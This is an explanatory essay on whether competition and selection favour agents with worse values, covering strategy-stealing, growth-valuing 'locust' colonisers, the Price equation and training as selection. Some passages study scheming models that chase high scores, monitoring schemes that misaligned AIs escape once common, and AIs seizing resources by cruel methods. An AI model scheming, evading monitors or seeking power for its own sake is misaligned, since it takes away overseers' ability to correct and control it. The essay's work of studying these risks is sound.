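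Wanting to keep people alive can put a competitor at a disadvantage. However large that disadvantage is, it comes from a value that nearly everybody would call good, not from a mistake about what works.

An enemy could also manipulate the humans instead of killing them. If an AI's goal is to do whatever Paul wants, anyone who manipulates Paul also redirects the AI. Paul could protect himself by talking to others only under strict controls, but he may value ordinary conversation too much to give it up. His vulnerability then involves both efficacy and value, because his poor judgement makes him easy to fool and his love of company keeps him in contact with people who might fool him.

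### Scruples, threats and recklessness

Some people care about how they get resources as well as what they do with them, so a rival without their scruples, such as Thorstad's objection to robbing banks, could pull ahead. Christiano expects the effect to be fairly small, because most of what people want in the short term is compatible with gathering resources and defending themselves. But he thinks strong scruples would probably make the strategy-stealing assumption fail, unless the majority agreed to crush anyone unscrupulous.

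In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai suggests that the best way for an AI to gain resources might involve creating huge numbers of suffering minds inside computers. An AI might choose such a method because humans would refuse to copy it. Christiano replies that it is unclear whether this is possible. The AI would need a method that was both cruel and more productive than the humane alternatives. Cotton planters found one in forced gang labour, so the possibility is hard to dismiss. A side that refused to use such a method would fall behind because its values were better, even if it made no mistakes.

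Threats can give an advantage to a very small group. In Christiano's example, 99% of agents hold value X and 1% hold value Y. The Y-agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. If each side cares only about its own share, the Y-agents risk 1 point for a chance to gain 49, so the threat is worth making if the X-agents will give in more than 2% of the time. If the X-agents made a similar threat to get the last 1%, they would risk 99 points to gain 1, and would need the Y-agents to give in more than 99% of the time.

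The X-agents therefore can't copy the threat profitably, even if they are just as ruthless. That part of the difference is due to size. But a tiny minority that cared about everyone else would have the same favourable odds and still wouldn't threaten to kill them, so it is small groups with terrible values that have the advantage.

Recklessness creates a different problem, because humans might be able to copy it but regret doing so. Suppose an AI with 1% of resources speeds up its growth by accepting a 1% risk of destroying everything. If all 99 human groups independently take the same risk, they keep their 99% share, but the total chance of disaster rises to about 63%. Taylor's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the shares always add up to the same total.

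Christiano thinks recklessness matters less than deliberate destruction, since someone who tries to kill everybody is much more likely to do it than someone who merely takes risks, though he acknowledges that technology could change this. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, adds that small groups have less reason to help prevent a disaster, although they benefit as much as anyone when others prevent it. Nearly everyone would call it wrong not to care whether the world survives, but an agent with that value gains from it as long as the risks it takes don't end in disaster.

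### Spending on the present

People want many things besides influence over the distant future. Suppose the AI puts all its resources into future influence and humans put in a tenth of theirs. Out of every 100 units, the AI invests 1 and humans invest 9.9. The AI's share of the investment is

1 / (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9%.

Its share has grown from 1% to about 9%, even though it is no smarter than the humans, because they have spent 89.1 units on things they wanted sooner.

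Christiano considers this a one-time advantage. That is right if the humans put their tenth into a fund and leave it alone, because the fund can then grow as fast as the AI's investments. But if they kept withdrawing money, like the impatient traders in the market models, their fund would grow more slowly than the investments of an AI that wanted only growth. If the AI's investments grew by 5% a year and withdrawals limited the fund's growth to 4%, the AI would catch up after about 240 years. Christiano suggests that a human majority could recover some of the loss by taxing savers.

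This disadvantage comes from what people value, but whether their values are mistaken depends on the standard used to judge them. Parents who pay for a child's operation instead of investing the money have made no mistake by most moral standards. Dai objects that humans might still be wrong by the standard they would hold on reflection. If that standard gave much more weight to the long-run future, even a one-time loss could deprive them of much of what the universe might have offered. Christiano replies that he is also worried about people failing to understand or care about the long term.

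### Goals that are easy to share

AI systems with simple, explicit goals might cooperate easily by merging those goals, as a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser could. Humans who don't yet know what they want cannot write down a merged goal, so they might fail to form 99 coalitions as efficient as the AI's.

Christiano thinks humans could manage this with fair rules for dividing what they produce, votes to block certain uses, or lotteries. For example, 99 people with equal holdings could pool them and draw lots for control. Each would have a 1 in 99 chance of controlling the whole pool, so their expected influence would stay the same, and the winner could act as one agent. But few people would enter if they thought a stranger might win and do something dreadful. Christiano accepts that these methods work much better among people who trust one another or want similar things.

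The humans' difficulty is partly a lack of efficacy, because better institutions would reduce it. It also comes from what they value, since complicated and unsettled goals are harder to combine. Simple goals are easier to combine, which is an advantage whether they are good or bad.

Simple values may also be easier to spread. Christiano imagines an ideology that tells people to maximise the complexity of the universe and persuades them more easily than subtler views do. Its followers could then gain influence by arguing for it, and people with subtler values couldn't copy them. The listeners may be making a mistake by their own standards, particularly if somebody used a computer to search through every possible argument for one that worked. But the followers' success depends on what the ideology recommends as well as on the listeners' bad judgement. Christiano ranks persuasion above human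 fragility because it could matter before anyone builds powerful AI.

### Does an obedient AI inherit human mistakes?

Dai mainly objects that the human side cannot make full use of AI systems that defer to human judgement. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. A corrigible AI that goes along with its user's mistakes will do worse than an unaligned AI that plans for itself. The user, for example, may not realise that some resource is worth having.

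Dai compares this to playing chess against a superhuman AI. You might know that your opponent is taking better positions on the board without knowing how to respond. You could keep up only by letting an AI of your own that plays to win make all your moves, instead of choosing them yourself.

Christiano replies that people need not give an AI narrow instructions, such as to start a car company. They can tell it to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" and leave the details to it. The AI should follow the preferences its user would have after thinking carefully, including the preference to stay in control. If the user would expect a rival's resources to be more useful than the ones his own AI is gathering, his AI should gather those instead.

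Dai answers that Christiano's earlier writings describe much more limited deference, such as taking the action a user would most approve of. He suspects that Christiano relies on narrow preferences to argue that the AI is safe and on broad ones to argue that it can compete. Christiano says the limited methods are only steps in training and that the finished system would understand far more than its user.

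This reply shows how a deferential AI could make good plans, but it makes the AI's job much harder, because the AI must correctly predict what its user would want after careful thought, sometimes when the user can't check the answer. Christiano agrees that the AI still has to be trying to do the right thing, and thinks the main way his approach could fail is that it won't be. The handicap Dai describes comes from a value, the wish to stay in charge, combined with people's poor judgement. Better judgement would reduce the handicap without requiring anyone to give up that wish.

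### Stopping a rival instead of copying it

Christiano concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption "isn't really true", but he thinks it is close enough that people can basically act as if it held, and then consider each possible failure separately. In a poll on the forum where he published the essay, 18 of the 23 people who gave an estimate saw less than a 50% chance that the assumption is a good enough approximation. The poll is small and self-selected, but it suggests that readers can accept Christiano's list of failures and still reject his conclusion.

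Finally, he argues that a large majority does not have to copy a minority, because it can stop the minority from doing something bad. Taylor proves that in some games a majority can win a much larger share of the prize than its share of the players. In one, every player names a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who name the most popular number divide the prize. A majority that secretly agrees on a random number always wins, and the other players together can expect at most 0.1% of the prize.

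*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) works out when punishment is enough to stop AI systems with bad values from spreading. In the model, AI systems multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned systems leave a share *x* of their resources for humans, while misaligned systems leave nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned system with probability *q* and take away a fraction *σ* of its resources. Misaligned systems spread only if *σq* is less than *x*, meaning they expect to lose a smaller share to the monitors than aligned systems leave for humans.

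Suppose aligned systems leave 10% for humans, and monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and confiscate 40% of what each one has. A misaligned system then loses 20% on average, more than the 10% an aligned system gives up, so its bad values are a handicap. But if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, detection becomes less likely as more of them are misaligned. Misaligned systems then die out if they start below half of the population and take over if they start above it. If they become harder to catch, so that even fully aligned monitors would detect only 30% of them, the tipping point falls to about 17%. Mohseni therefore recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

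The formula works the same way whatever the monitors punish. For example, a majority of slaveholders could fine anyone who freed a slave, which would make freeing slaves an even greater handicap.

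## Rivals that want growth for its own sake

Christiano expects humans to lose some ground to an AI because they spend part of their resources on the present. An agent that values expansion and resource use for their own sake, which some writers call a "locust", would make that loss harder to contain because it has no other goals to spend resources on. A paperclip maximiser must eventually turn some of its steel into paperclips, but a locust can put all of it into more factories, or use it up to reach the next source of steel a little sooner.

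Most writing about rivals that want growth for its own sake concerns space colonisation, where expansion could continue for billions of years and rules would be hard to enforce.

### A wildfire in space

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson models colonists who land at a star, build up resources there, and launch small ships he calls seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights over an empty star, so whoever lands first keeps it. Each colony makes its own decisions, and different colonies want different things.

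Suppose most colonies wait until they can launch 100 seeds, and one seed in 20 survives the journey, so each colony has five successors. A hastier group leaves when it can afford only 20 seeds, so each of its colonies has one successor. The hasty group never grows in number, but it gets further ahead with every generation until it has the frontier to itself. Hanson shows that a stable frontier moves at the highest possible value of

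*x*/*T*, subject to *N*/*A* ≥ 1,

where *x* is the distance between one colony and the next, *T* is the time between them, *N* is the number of seeds a colony launches, and *A* is the number it must launch for one to survive. If more than one seed per colony survived on average, some colonists could give up the extra successors and move faster.

Colonists who value anything that slows them down fall behind. Hanson concludes that far enough from the starting point, the leading colonists will mainly value whatever keeps them in the lead. He compares them to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

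In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom described a similar danger that could arise without anyone leaving Earth. He imagined digital minds that can copy themselves and compete for work. Minds that spend time enjoying play, art or company could lose out to minds that only work. If consciousness were also inefficient, competition might favour minds that handed more and more of their thinking to unconscious software. The economy could then flourish even though it no longer contained anyone whose life mattered.

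### When agreement helps

In a 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith separates two problems that people often conflate when discussing ruthless competition. The first is that some contests, such as arms races and overfishing, leave everyone worse off. Participants can solve this by agreeing to stop, if each can trust the others to keep the agreement.

Suppose a paperclip maximiser and people who want happy lives are racing for the stars. Each side will end up with half the stars however fast they both go, but racing burns 90% of what they capture. Both sides would rather have ten times as much left over, so both have a reason to slow down.

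A growth-valuing agent has no such reason to slow down, because it likes the race and has no other plans for the resources an agreement would save. The other side might still be able to offer it territory. An agent that expected to win half the stars might slow down in exchange for 60% of them, but if it expected to win them all, nobody could offer it anything better. Carlsmith considers this a harder problem than the arms race, because it would remain even if everyone could make perfectly reliable promises.

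He also admits that the example is slightly unfair, because he can pick any rival he likes and has picked one that wants exactly what everyone else would agree to avoid. Such an agent is possible and would have an advantage over agents with good values, but that doesn't mean anyone will build it.

### Expand first, enjoy later

In a 2012 post on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium, Carl Shulman had already disputed the size of the advantage. He imagines two neighbouring civilisations, the Eudaimonians, who want to fill the universe with people leading rich, happy lives, and the Locusts, who want only to expand. The Eudaimonians too can colonise at close to full speed, if they wait until they reach the most distant galaxies available before they start creating happy people.

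The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry instructions for what to do at the end. But every probe already needs an AI, star maps and a library of technology, so the extra instructions might add only a billionth to its data and slow it by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be about a hundredth of a light year behind. Collisions with dust and the uneven spacing of stars would matter far more. The probes could also keep the instructions from changing along the way by checking redundant copies of their data against each other.

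The Eudaimonians would also burn resources for speed at first, since reaching more stars lets them create more happy lives. They would stop once there were few places left to reach, so they would never need to burn the last stars they colonised.

In the comments, Hanson agreed that this could work if the Eudaimonians first competed as hard as everyone else, but thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. The Eudaimonians can wait to get what they value, like the trust saving for its statue, but people who want to relieve hunger now cannot.

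### What an extra 1% of speed is worth

Shulman's trillionth refers to the resources needed to carry instructions, while Carlsmith worries about a rival that consumes whole galaxies for a small gain in speed. Near the speed of light, even small gains take a lot of energy. Raising a probe from 99% to 99.99% of light speed makes it 1% faster but takes more than eleven times as much energy.

Suppose a growth-valuing agent burns 90% of the resources it takes to expand 1% faster than a rival that burns nothing. If the two expand in separate regions for the same length of time, the faster one gains about 3% more volume, because volume grows with the cube of distance and 1.01³ is about 1.03. If they start from nearly the same place and compete for the same territory, the faster one reaches almost every star first.

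In the table, each side can reach 100 units of resources in the separate case, and the sides compete for 200 units in the shared case.

| | Growth-valuing agent takes | And has left | Rival takes | And has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate regions | 103 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Same territory, rival burns nothing | Almost 200 | About 20 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Same territory, rival burns as much | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |

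In separate regions, the growth-valuing agent ends up with a tenth as much as its rival, so its preference for burning resources is a severe handicap if we measure what each has left. In a shared territory, the rival does best by burning as much as the growth-valuing agent does. It then keeps half the stars, but only a tenth of what it could have used for happy lives. If reaching the highest speed required burning everything, this strategy would leave the rival with nothing to use for happy lives.

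How much territory the two sides share depends on where they start. Assume that their probes can fly past each other and that whoever lands first keeps the star. The slower side then wins a ball of space with a radius of

*d* × 1.01 / (1.01² − 1) ≈ 50*d*,

where *d* is the distance between their starting points. If they start 10 light years apart, the ball has a radius of about 500 light years, which is negligible beside the billions of light years the faster side can cover. If they start 100 million light years apart, the radius is about 5 billion light years.

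Nobody can expand forever, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. If the limit were 5 billion light years, the slower side in the second case would win about 32% of the space within its reach. With Shulman's penalty of a trillionth, even two civilisations that started 10 light years apart would divide the reachable universe almost equally, since the ball of space that the slower side could reach first would be 5 trillion light years in radius. Shulman grants that any penalty would be too much if unclaimed resources were unlimited.

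Shulman's conclusion and Carlsmith's worry are therefore compatible. The Eudaimonians have little to fear if extra burning soon stops adding speed or if their rivals start far away, but a nearby rival that gains even 1% by burning things they are unwilling to burn is a much greater threat.

### Keeping what one has taken

Reaching a star first is worth much less if someone else can take it later. Hanson's model leaves out differences in the resources needed for defence. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2026), Beren Millidge argues that defenders would have the advantage in a fully colonised universe, though he cautions that he is not a physicist.

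Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours illustrates the reasoning with an imagined war between two neighbouring galaxies, 2.5 million light years apart. If the attacker could combine lasers from across its galaxy, it could destroy a planet almost instantly and without warning. But it would be aiming where the target was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. A defender that spread its people among billions of moving habitats would be almost impossible to hit.

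The attacker could instead throw heavy objects at close to light speed and steer them as they approached. These are slower than light, so the defender might have a quarter of a million years to prepare, and it would only need to push them slightly off course. Invasion ships would have the further problem of slowing down. An extract from Millidge's essay in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains that these ships must carry fuel for braking and burn more fuel at the start to accelerate that extra weight.

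The essay *Colder Wars* takes nearly the opposite view, that deterrence would fail in space and pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed. Part of the disagreement may be about timing. Wiblin accepts that a civilisation living on one planet, as ours does, would be an easy target for a mature one, and that defence becomes easy only once a civilisation has spread out and prepared.

Easy defence also makes the initial race for resources more important. Wiblin expects a "land grab" lasting a few million years to settle who owns what, after which the slower side could keep its share but not recover what it had lost. If attack is easier, the slower side might have to keep building weapons indefinitely, and a neighbour that valued growth would willingly build more. That neighbour would still have reason to avoid wars in which it would lose more than it captured, unless it valued using up resources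 even when this made it smaller.

One commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that defence is easier at about 80%, and so expects that leaving growth-valuing agents alone would lose roughly 20% of the future's value. The 80% is only a personal guess, but on this reasoning the expected loss depends on whether defence is easier, which is a question about physics and engineering.

### Is concern about suffering a handicap?

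Few people would set out to build a pure Locust, but ordinary values may also differ in how much they slow expansion. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (Buhler 2023) argues that we should expect the values most favourable to expansion to be more common among the most powerful civilisations. Buhler expects competition within a civilisation to matter much more than competition between civilisations, unless the goals of those in control stop changing before expansion begins (early value lock-in).

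Buhler thinks the basic claim is almost trivially true but is unsure how strong the effect is, partly because of Shulman's argument. A commenter guesses that selection between civilisations is extremely weak and selection within them fairly weak. The commenter thinks the people now trying to control advanced AI seem keener on power than average, but not drastically.

In a follow-up, Buhler applies the thesis to suffering. Suppose two groups want happiness, but only one cares about avoiding suffering. That group has to consider whether its expansion will cause suffering, for instance through wars or software that can feel pain, while the other can just expand. Buhler therefore expects concern about suffering to become rarer among the most expansionist agents.

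Stopping to think could indeed be costly. If both groups travel at nearly the speed of light and the first leaves later, the share of distant space it reaches first is roughly

½ × (1 − delay in years / starting distance in light years).

If two civilisations started a million light years apart, a delay of a thousand years would reduce the cautious one's share only from 50% to 49.95%. For two groups 10 light years apart, a delay of five years would reduce it to 25%. If they started on the same planet, any delay would let the other group reach everything first, unless they had agreed how to divide the stars. This supports Buhler's view that competition within a civilisation is more dangerous than competition between civilisations.

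However, the first group doesn't have to finish thinking before it leaves. Shulman points out that probes could carry an instruction to obey orders sent after them. The group could launch at once and decide over the next million years how to create happy people without creating miserable ones.

A group that wants to prevent suffering can't postpone preventing the suffering that expansion itself would cause. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* warns that advanced AI might make wide use of programs that resemble pain, because "profit and power may take precedence over pity". The paper very roughly estimates a 70% chance that human colonisation of space would cause more suffering than it reduces. Even if that is right, the fastest way to expand may not be a painful one. A commenter on Buhler's essay compares advanced technology to a mountain summit. If many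 paths lead to the top, people who refuse to take a cruel one can choose another, but if the only path is cruel, they will never get there.

Shulman also expects probes to consist mostly of engines, fuel and shielding, with little room for minds that could suffer. In that case, people who weigh suffering against happiness might accept a little suffering during the journey for the sake of a much better future, and expand as fast as anyone. People who refuse to cause any suffering would have a competitive handicap.

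Concern about suffering could also be a reason to expand, if expanding would stop others from causing more of it. The most extreme form of this concern might make people dangerous rather than weak. Another commenter suggests that those who care only about preventing suffering might try to destroy everything within reach, perhaps by triggering a collapse of empty space into a different physical state. Nobody knows whether this is possible, but if it is, a group might need very few resources to do it.

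### Prevention and its dangers

The narrowest remedy is to ban building agents that value growth for its own sake, without restricting other values. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of control over competition, at least competition with such agents.

If Shulman is right, such a ban would be harder to enforce. Patient Eudaimonians would behave almost exactly like Locusts until they had finished expanding, so inspectors could not rely on conduct to tell the two apart. Inspectors would have to find out an AI's ultimate goals before it left.

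In an email exchange with Wei Dai in March 1998, Hanson noted that enforcing property rights would slow the wave of colonists, and that the resources needed to catch anyone who slipped ahead would rise roughly exponentially with their lead. For example, a probe that left at 99% of light speed with a one-year head start could stay ahead of pursuers travelling at 99.9% for another 110 years, and by then it might have copied itself at many stars.

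A broader remedy is to limit expansion itself, along with reproduction or weapons production. Everyone would then have to give something up, including people who would put the stars to good use. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the philosopher Phil Torres, objects that exaggerated fears of conflict in space could delay or prevent human flourishing there. Limits might also leave their supporters weak against any aliens who had accepted none. Carlsmith thinks we may well be alone in the part of the universe we can reach, which would make this less of a worry.

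Limits might not be needed everywhere. Dai suggested to Hanson that if competing regions had to race only at their borders, they could leave their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that this would last long, but said someone would need to work out a model to be sure.

Value lock-in would prevent competition within a civilisation from gradually replacing its values, but it would also preserve any mistakes in them. Bostrom's 2004 remedy for such competition was a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the highest level, which could be anything from a democratic world government to a powerful AI. It could tax agents that only grow and subsidise those that spend time on worthwhile things, so that good values would no longer be a handicap.

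Anyone with enough power to suppress future rivals could also do terrible things. Carlsmith fears tyranny, stagnation and incompetence, and compares such suppression to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. People who argue for a wise world government also may not get the one they had in mind.

We can use the commenter's estimate to judge roughly how much risk might be worth taking. Suppose a world government would stop every growth-valuing agent but had a 30% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny under which nothing of value survived. Accepting that government would be worse than doing nothing and losing 20%. But if we learned that attack was much easier than defence, so that doing nothing would lose almost everything, the same government might be worth the risk. The case for a ban on building such agents depends less on these numbers, as long as people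 can enforce the ban without giving anyone that much power.

### What would such a world be like?

The stakes also depend on how bad a world of growth-valuing agents would be. Bostrom fears that it would contain no one whose life mattered. Carlsmith agrees that it could be terrible, or even full of suffering, but thinks it might be better than the word "locust" suggests. Such agents would have to solve new problems and build spaceships, so they would probably need to be highly intelligent and keep learning. If any mind that can model itself is conscious, their world would contain a great deal of consciousness.

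Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure and beauty, and doubts that any cooperation among such agents would extend to the weak. But competition might produce a changing variety of agents, as it has among plankton. He suggests that we might feel about such a world as we do about nature, which has beauty and diversity along with a great deal of killing.

In Hanson's model, colonised space would also be mostly empty. Colonists who fell behind would hurry to catch up with the frontier instead of building lasting civilisations. If the active frontier were a shell 1% as deep as the distance it had travelled, it would contain about 3% of the colonised volume. The rest would have little activity, however much consciousness or variety the frontier had.

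The first colonists might leave room for others, because they would ignore resources that could not support rapid growth. These might include most starlight and much of the matter in stars. Hanson notes that a second wave, with different values, could follow more slowly and live on these resources. By the cube rule, a wave moving at 79% of the first wave's speed would reach about half as much space. People who wanted long and happy lives could live there if they were content with slow growth and the growth-valuing agents had not come back for the remaining resources.

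## Whether selection changes what agents want

The colonists who remain at the front of Hanson's wave want little except to stay there, because those who wanted other things fell behind. This changes the mix of goals even if no individual colonist's goals change. Goals can also change within an agent, or between an agent and its copies. Both kinds of change count when we ask whether competition alters what agents want.

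### The Price equation

The population geneticist George Price published a formula in 1970 that adds the two kinds together. Let *z* be how much of some trait an agent has, and let *w* be the number of copies it leaves, divided by the average for the whole population. An agent that survives counts as one of its own copies. The average value of *z* then changes from one round to the next by

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E[*w*Δ*z*].

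The selection part, Cov(*w*, *z*), is a covariance that is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. In the transmission part, Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between an agent and its copies, and E means the average over all agents. This part is zero if every copy matches its original.

Suppose half the agents in a large population value power for its own sake and grow by 5% a round, while the rest grow by 4%. Give each power-valuing agent a *z* of 1 and every other agent a *z* of 0, so that the average of *z* is the share who value power. The whole population grows by 4.5%, so the selection part is

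0.5 × 0.5 × (1.05 − 1.04) / 1.045 ≈ 0.0024.

If goals copy perfectly, the share of agents that value power rises from 50% to about 50.24% in one round. At these growth rates, it would reach 90% after about 230 rounds.

Now suppose that people inspect the copies each round and correct 1% of those that come from power-valuing agents, so that they no longer value power. The transmission part becomes

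0.5 × (1.05 / 1.045) × (−0.01) ≈ −0.0050.

The total is about −0.0026, so the share falls by 0.26 percentage points instead of rising by 0.24. Agents that value power still multiply faster than the others, but they lose more copies to correction than they gain through growth.

Correcting 1% of the copies is barely enough to stop agents from valuing power. If the inspectors corrected only 0.5%, the power-valuing share would settle at 47.5%. At 1%, the goal disappears very slowly, because the corrections reduce the power-valuing agents' growth rate from 5% to just under the other agents' 4%. Once power-valuing agents were rare, halving their share again would take about 1,400 rounds. Transmission can also increase the share. If nobody corrected anything and faulty training made 1% of the other agents' copies value power, the share would rise by about 0.74 points in the first round.

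The trait in the equation could be honesty, patience, coherence or a desire for paperclips. Competition would improve coherence and leave the content of goals unchanged only if coherent agents grew faster and content made no difference to growth or copying. Neither condition holds in general. The mine owner with cyclic preferences grew richer than her coherent neighbour because she used a more profitable and more dangerous method, so the incoherent agent's share of their combined wealth rose.

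### When a goal makes no difference

A goal is neutral if agents who hold it do as well, on average, as rivals who don't. For example, two trusts might save everything until the year 2500, when one will build a statue of a horse and the other a statue of a fish. Both have the same reasons to invest well and spend nothing before then, so selection can't favour either. But the goals are neutral only in these circumstances. If donors prefer horses, the horse trust will grow faster.

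The share of agents with a neutral goal still changes by chance, which biologists call drift. Suppose 100 new agents replace the previous 100 each round, and each copies the goal of a randomly chosen predecessor. If half the agents start out wanting horse statues, that share will typically change by about 5 percentage points in one round. After about 140 rounds on average, all the agents will want the same statue. The chance that a neutral goal takes over equals its starting share, so even a goal held by only one agent has a 1% chance. A population can therefore end up with uniform values that never helped anyone compete.

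Drift can also eliminate a goal that helps the agents who hold it. Valuing power gained an agent 0.24 points a round, far less than the 5 points that luck typically adds or removes among 100 agents. If half of those 100 agents value power, that half still has about a 28% chance of dying out, by a standard approximation. Among 1,000 agents, the power-valuing half would almost certainly take over. A million copies of one AI model that succeed or fail together count as a single agent in this calculation, so luck matters a lot in a market with only a few models.

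A trait that brings no advantage can also spread if it accompanies one that does. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) cites the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev, who began breeding silver foxes in 1959 and selected them only for tameness. Within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats. The selection term of the Price equation includes such traits because it measures the covariance between a trait and fitness, whether or not the trait causes the fitness. A goal could likewise become common among successful agents without having contributed to their success.

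*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a small experiment in which the content of a model's answers drifted in this way. Zhong trained a two-billion-parameter model on 2,400 questions, mostly about itself, its feelings and moral dilemmas. The model scored each of its answers from 0 to 9, with no instructions about what deserved a high score, and training made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Zhong ran this training 60 times, each time starting from the same model and using the same questions in the same order.

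All 60 runs ended differently. One model spoke as a Party loyalist, another professed love for the universe, and another produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. Most models were largely consistent from one question to the next. A model that happened to favour one style could go on rewarding it, so this is not pure drift. Zhong calls it a toy project, but it illustrates well how a process with no outside standard can produce fairly consistent characters whose content is close to arbitrary.

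### How means become ends

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill observed that people first want money for what it buys and then often come to want it for itself. A miser, for example, keeps his money rather than heat his house. Mill was describing a change within one person, but selection can also make wanting money for itself more common in a group, even if no member's wants change.

Suppose a charity raises money for flood defences and promotes whoever raises the most. Some of its staff care about floods, and others just enjoy raising money. The second group never turns down a donation because of its conditions or takes a month off fundraising to inspect a sea wall, so it tends to raise more and get promoted. After thirty years these people may run the charity, which will then keep raising money even if no flood defences are built.

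*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applies similar reasoning to AI training. It compares two kinds of model that would behave alike during training. A "schemer" tries to score well to gain influence for some long-term goal. A "fitness-seeker" wants to score well, or wants something else that leads developers to keep and use it. The schemer needs an extra piece of reasoning, so that it seeks high scores only as long as they serve its long-term goal. If scoring well is always the best strategy in training, this reasoning never affects what the model does. Redwood Research suggests that it might gradually disappear, leaving a model that wants high scores for their own sake.

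Both parts of the Price equation could contribute to this. Reasoning that never affects behaviour brings no advantage, so nothing preserves it when training happens to damage it. It may also take up some of the model's capacity. If checking what power is for reduces an agent's growth from 5% to 4.9% a round, an agent that skips the check will be about 1.6 times as large as one that doesn't after 500 rounds. In this way, an agent that wanted growth to cure diseases could have descendants that value growth for its own sake.

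The argument fails if it is sometimes useful to check whether a means still serves its end. A schemer that noticed high scores no longer brought influence could switch to something better, while a fitness-seeker would keep pursuing high scores. Selection should therefore preserve the difference between means and ends when the means that work change often, and erode it when the same means are rewarded for a very long time.

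### Do more capable models have more coherent goals?

Developers and customers prefer capable AI models, so if more capable models are also more coherent, competition will tend to increase coherence. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, gives some evidence that they are. The researchers asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then checked whether a single scale of values could account for each model's choices. More capable models fitted such a scale better and had fewer cycles in their preferences.

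The content of those preferences was less reassuring. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that it valued human lives in some countries well above lives in others. Selecting for coherence would not correct this, since the ranking is consistent. The models' values also grew more alike as the models became more capable, so what they valued changed as their coherence improved. But because this compares larger and smaller models that learned from much the same text, it can't show that competition caused the similarity.

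*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion. It tests an idea from the researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who suggested in 2023 that more intelligent entities behave less as if they had a single goal. The paper divides a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

A model's errors can come from bias, which means going wrong in the same way every time, such as always picking B when the answer is A, or from variance, which means going wrong differently on different attempts. A model with a consistent wrong goal would mostly show bias, while high variance would cause failures more like industrial accidents. The paper calls the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence" and finds that it rises as models reason for longer. In several settings it is also higher in larger models. In an artificial task built to study the effect of size,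 variance came to account for nearly all of the remaining error as the models grew.

Both papers could be right, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 60 and a variance of 40, while a large one has a bias² of 10 and a variance of 15. The large model has much less error of both kinds, so its behaviour is steadier. Yet variance makes up 60% of its error, compared with 40% for the small model, because bias² fell by a larger proportion. The papers also examine different behaviour. A model can rank outcomes sensibly when answering one-line questions and still act inconsistently partway through a long task.

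Competition between AI models probably puts more pressure on their total error than on the split between systematic and incoherent error. A customer who loses a day's work to an AI system's mistake loses it whether the system would repeat that mistake or make a different one next time. Developers will therefore reduce whichever kind of error is easier to reduce, which may not be the incoherent kind.

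### What training rewards

Training is a form of selection too, and researchers can observe it much more closely than a market. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a task, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Soubki and colleagues treat the possible answers as a population in which training makes some answers more common and others rarer. The Price equation then describes how any trait of the answers changes.

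For traits visible in the answer itself, the transmission part is zero and only selection remains, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. To test the equation, Soubki and colleagues gave a small model four-choice arithmetic questions, each with a suggestion from "another person". They rewarded the model only for correct answers and varied how often the suggestion was right. Then they tested it on 512 questions where every suggestion was wrong.

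| How often the suggestion was right in training | Effect of a wrong suggestion after training |
|---|---|
| 50%, 75% or 90% | The model followed almost every one |
| 10% or 25%, or no suggestions | Almost none |

The pattern makes sense because guessing among four answers succeeds 25% of the time, so following the suggestion beats guessing only if the suggestion is right more often than that. The selection part of the equation matched the change in the model's deference to within about 3 percentage points, although the reward did not explicitly include deference.

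Soubki and colleagues also followed 15 features inside a second model during 20 steps of training on word problems. Features that accompanied correct answers at the start generally became stronger, and those that accompanied wrong answers generally became weaker. The selection part of the equation closely predicted the change at each step, with a correlation of 0.98. The researchers had kept transmission at zero by freezing the parts of the model they were measuring, and they say freezing may be impractical in ordinary training. They also stress that the equation explains past changes and does not forecast a whole training run.

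Developers have had some success at forecasting with a simpler rule borrowed from population genetics. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes how its developers trained a language model, predicts that a behaviour will change in proportion to how common it is before reinforcement learning, multiplied by how much better than average it scores. A behaviour that starts at 1% will at first spread a tenth as fast as an equally well-rewarded one that starts at 10%. The developers also fitted a related formula for the reward itself on one run, and its predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. They used such predictions to design filters and reward changes that suppressed bad habits, such as unnecessary formatting.

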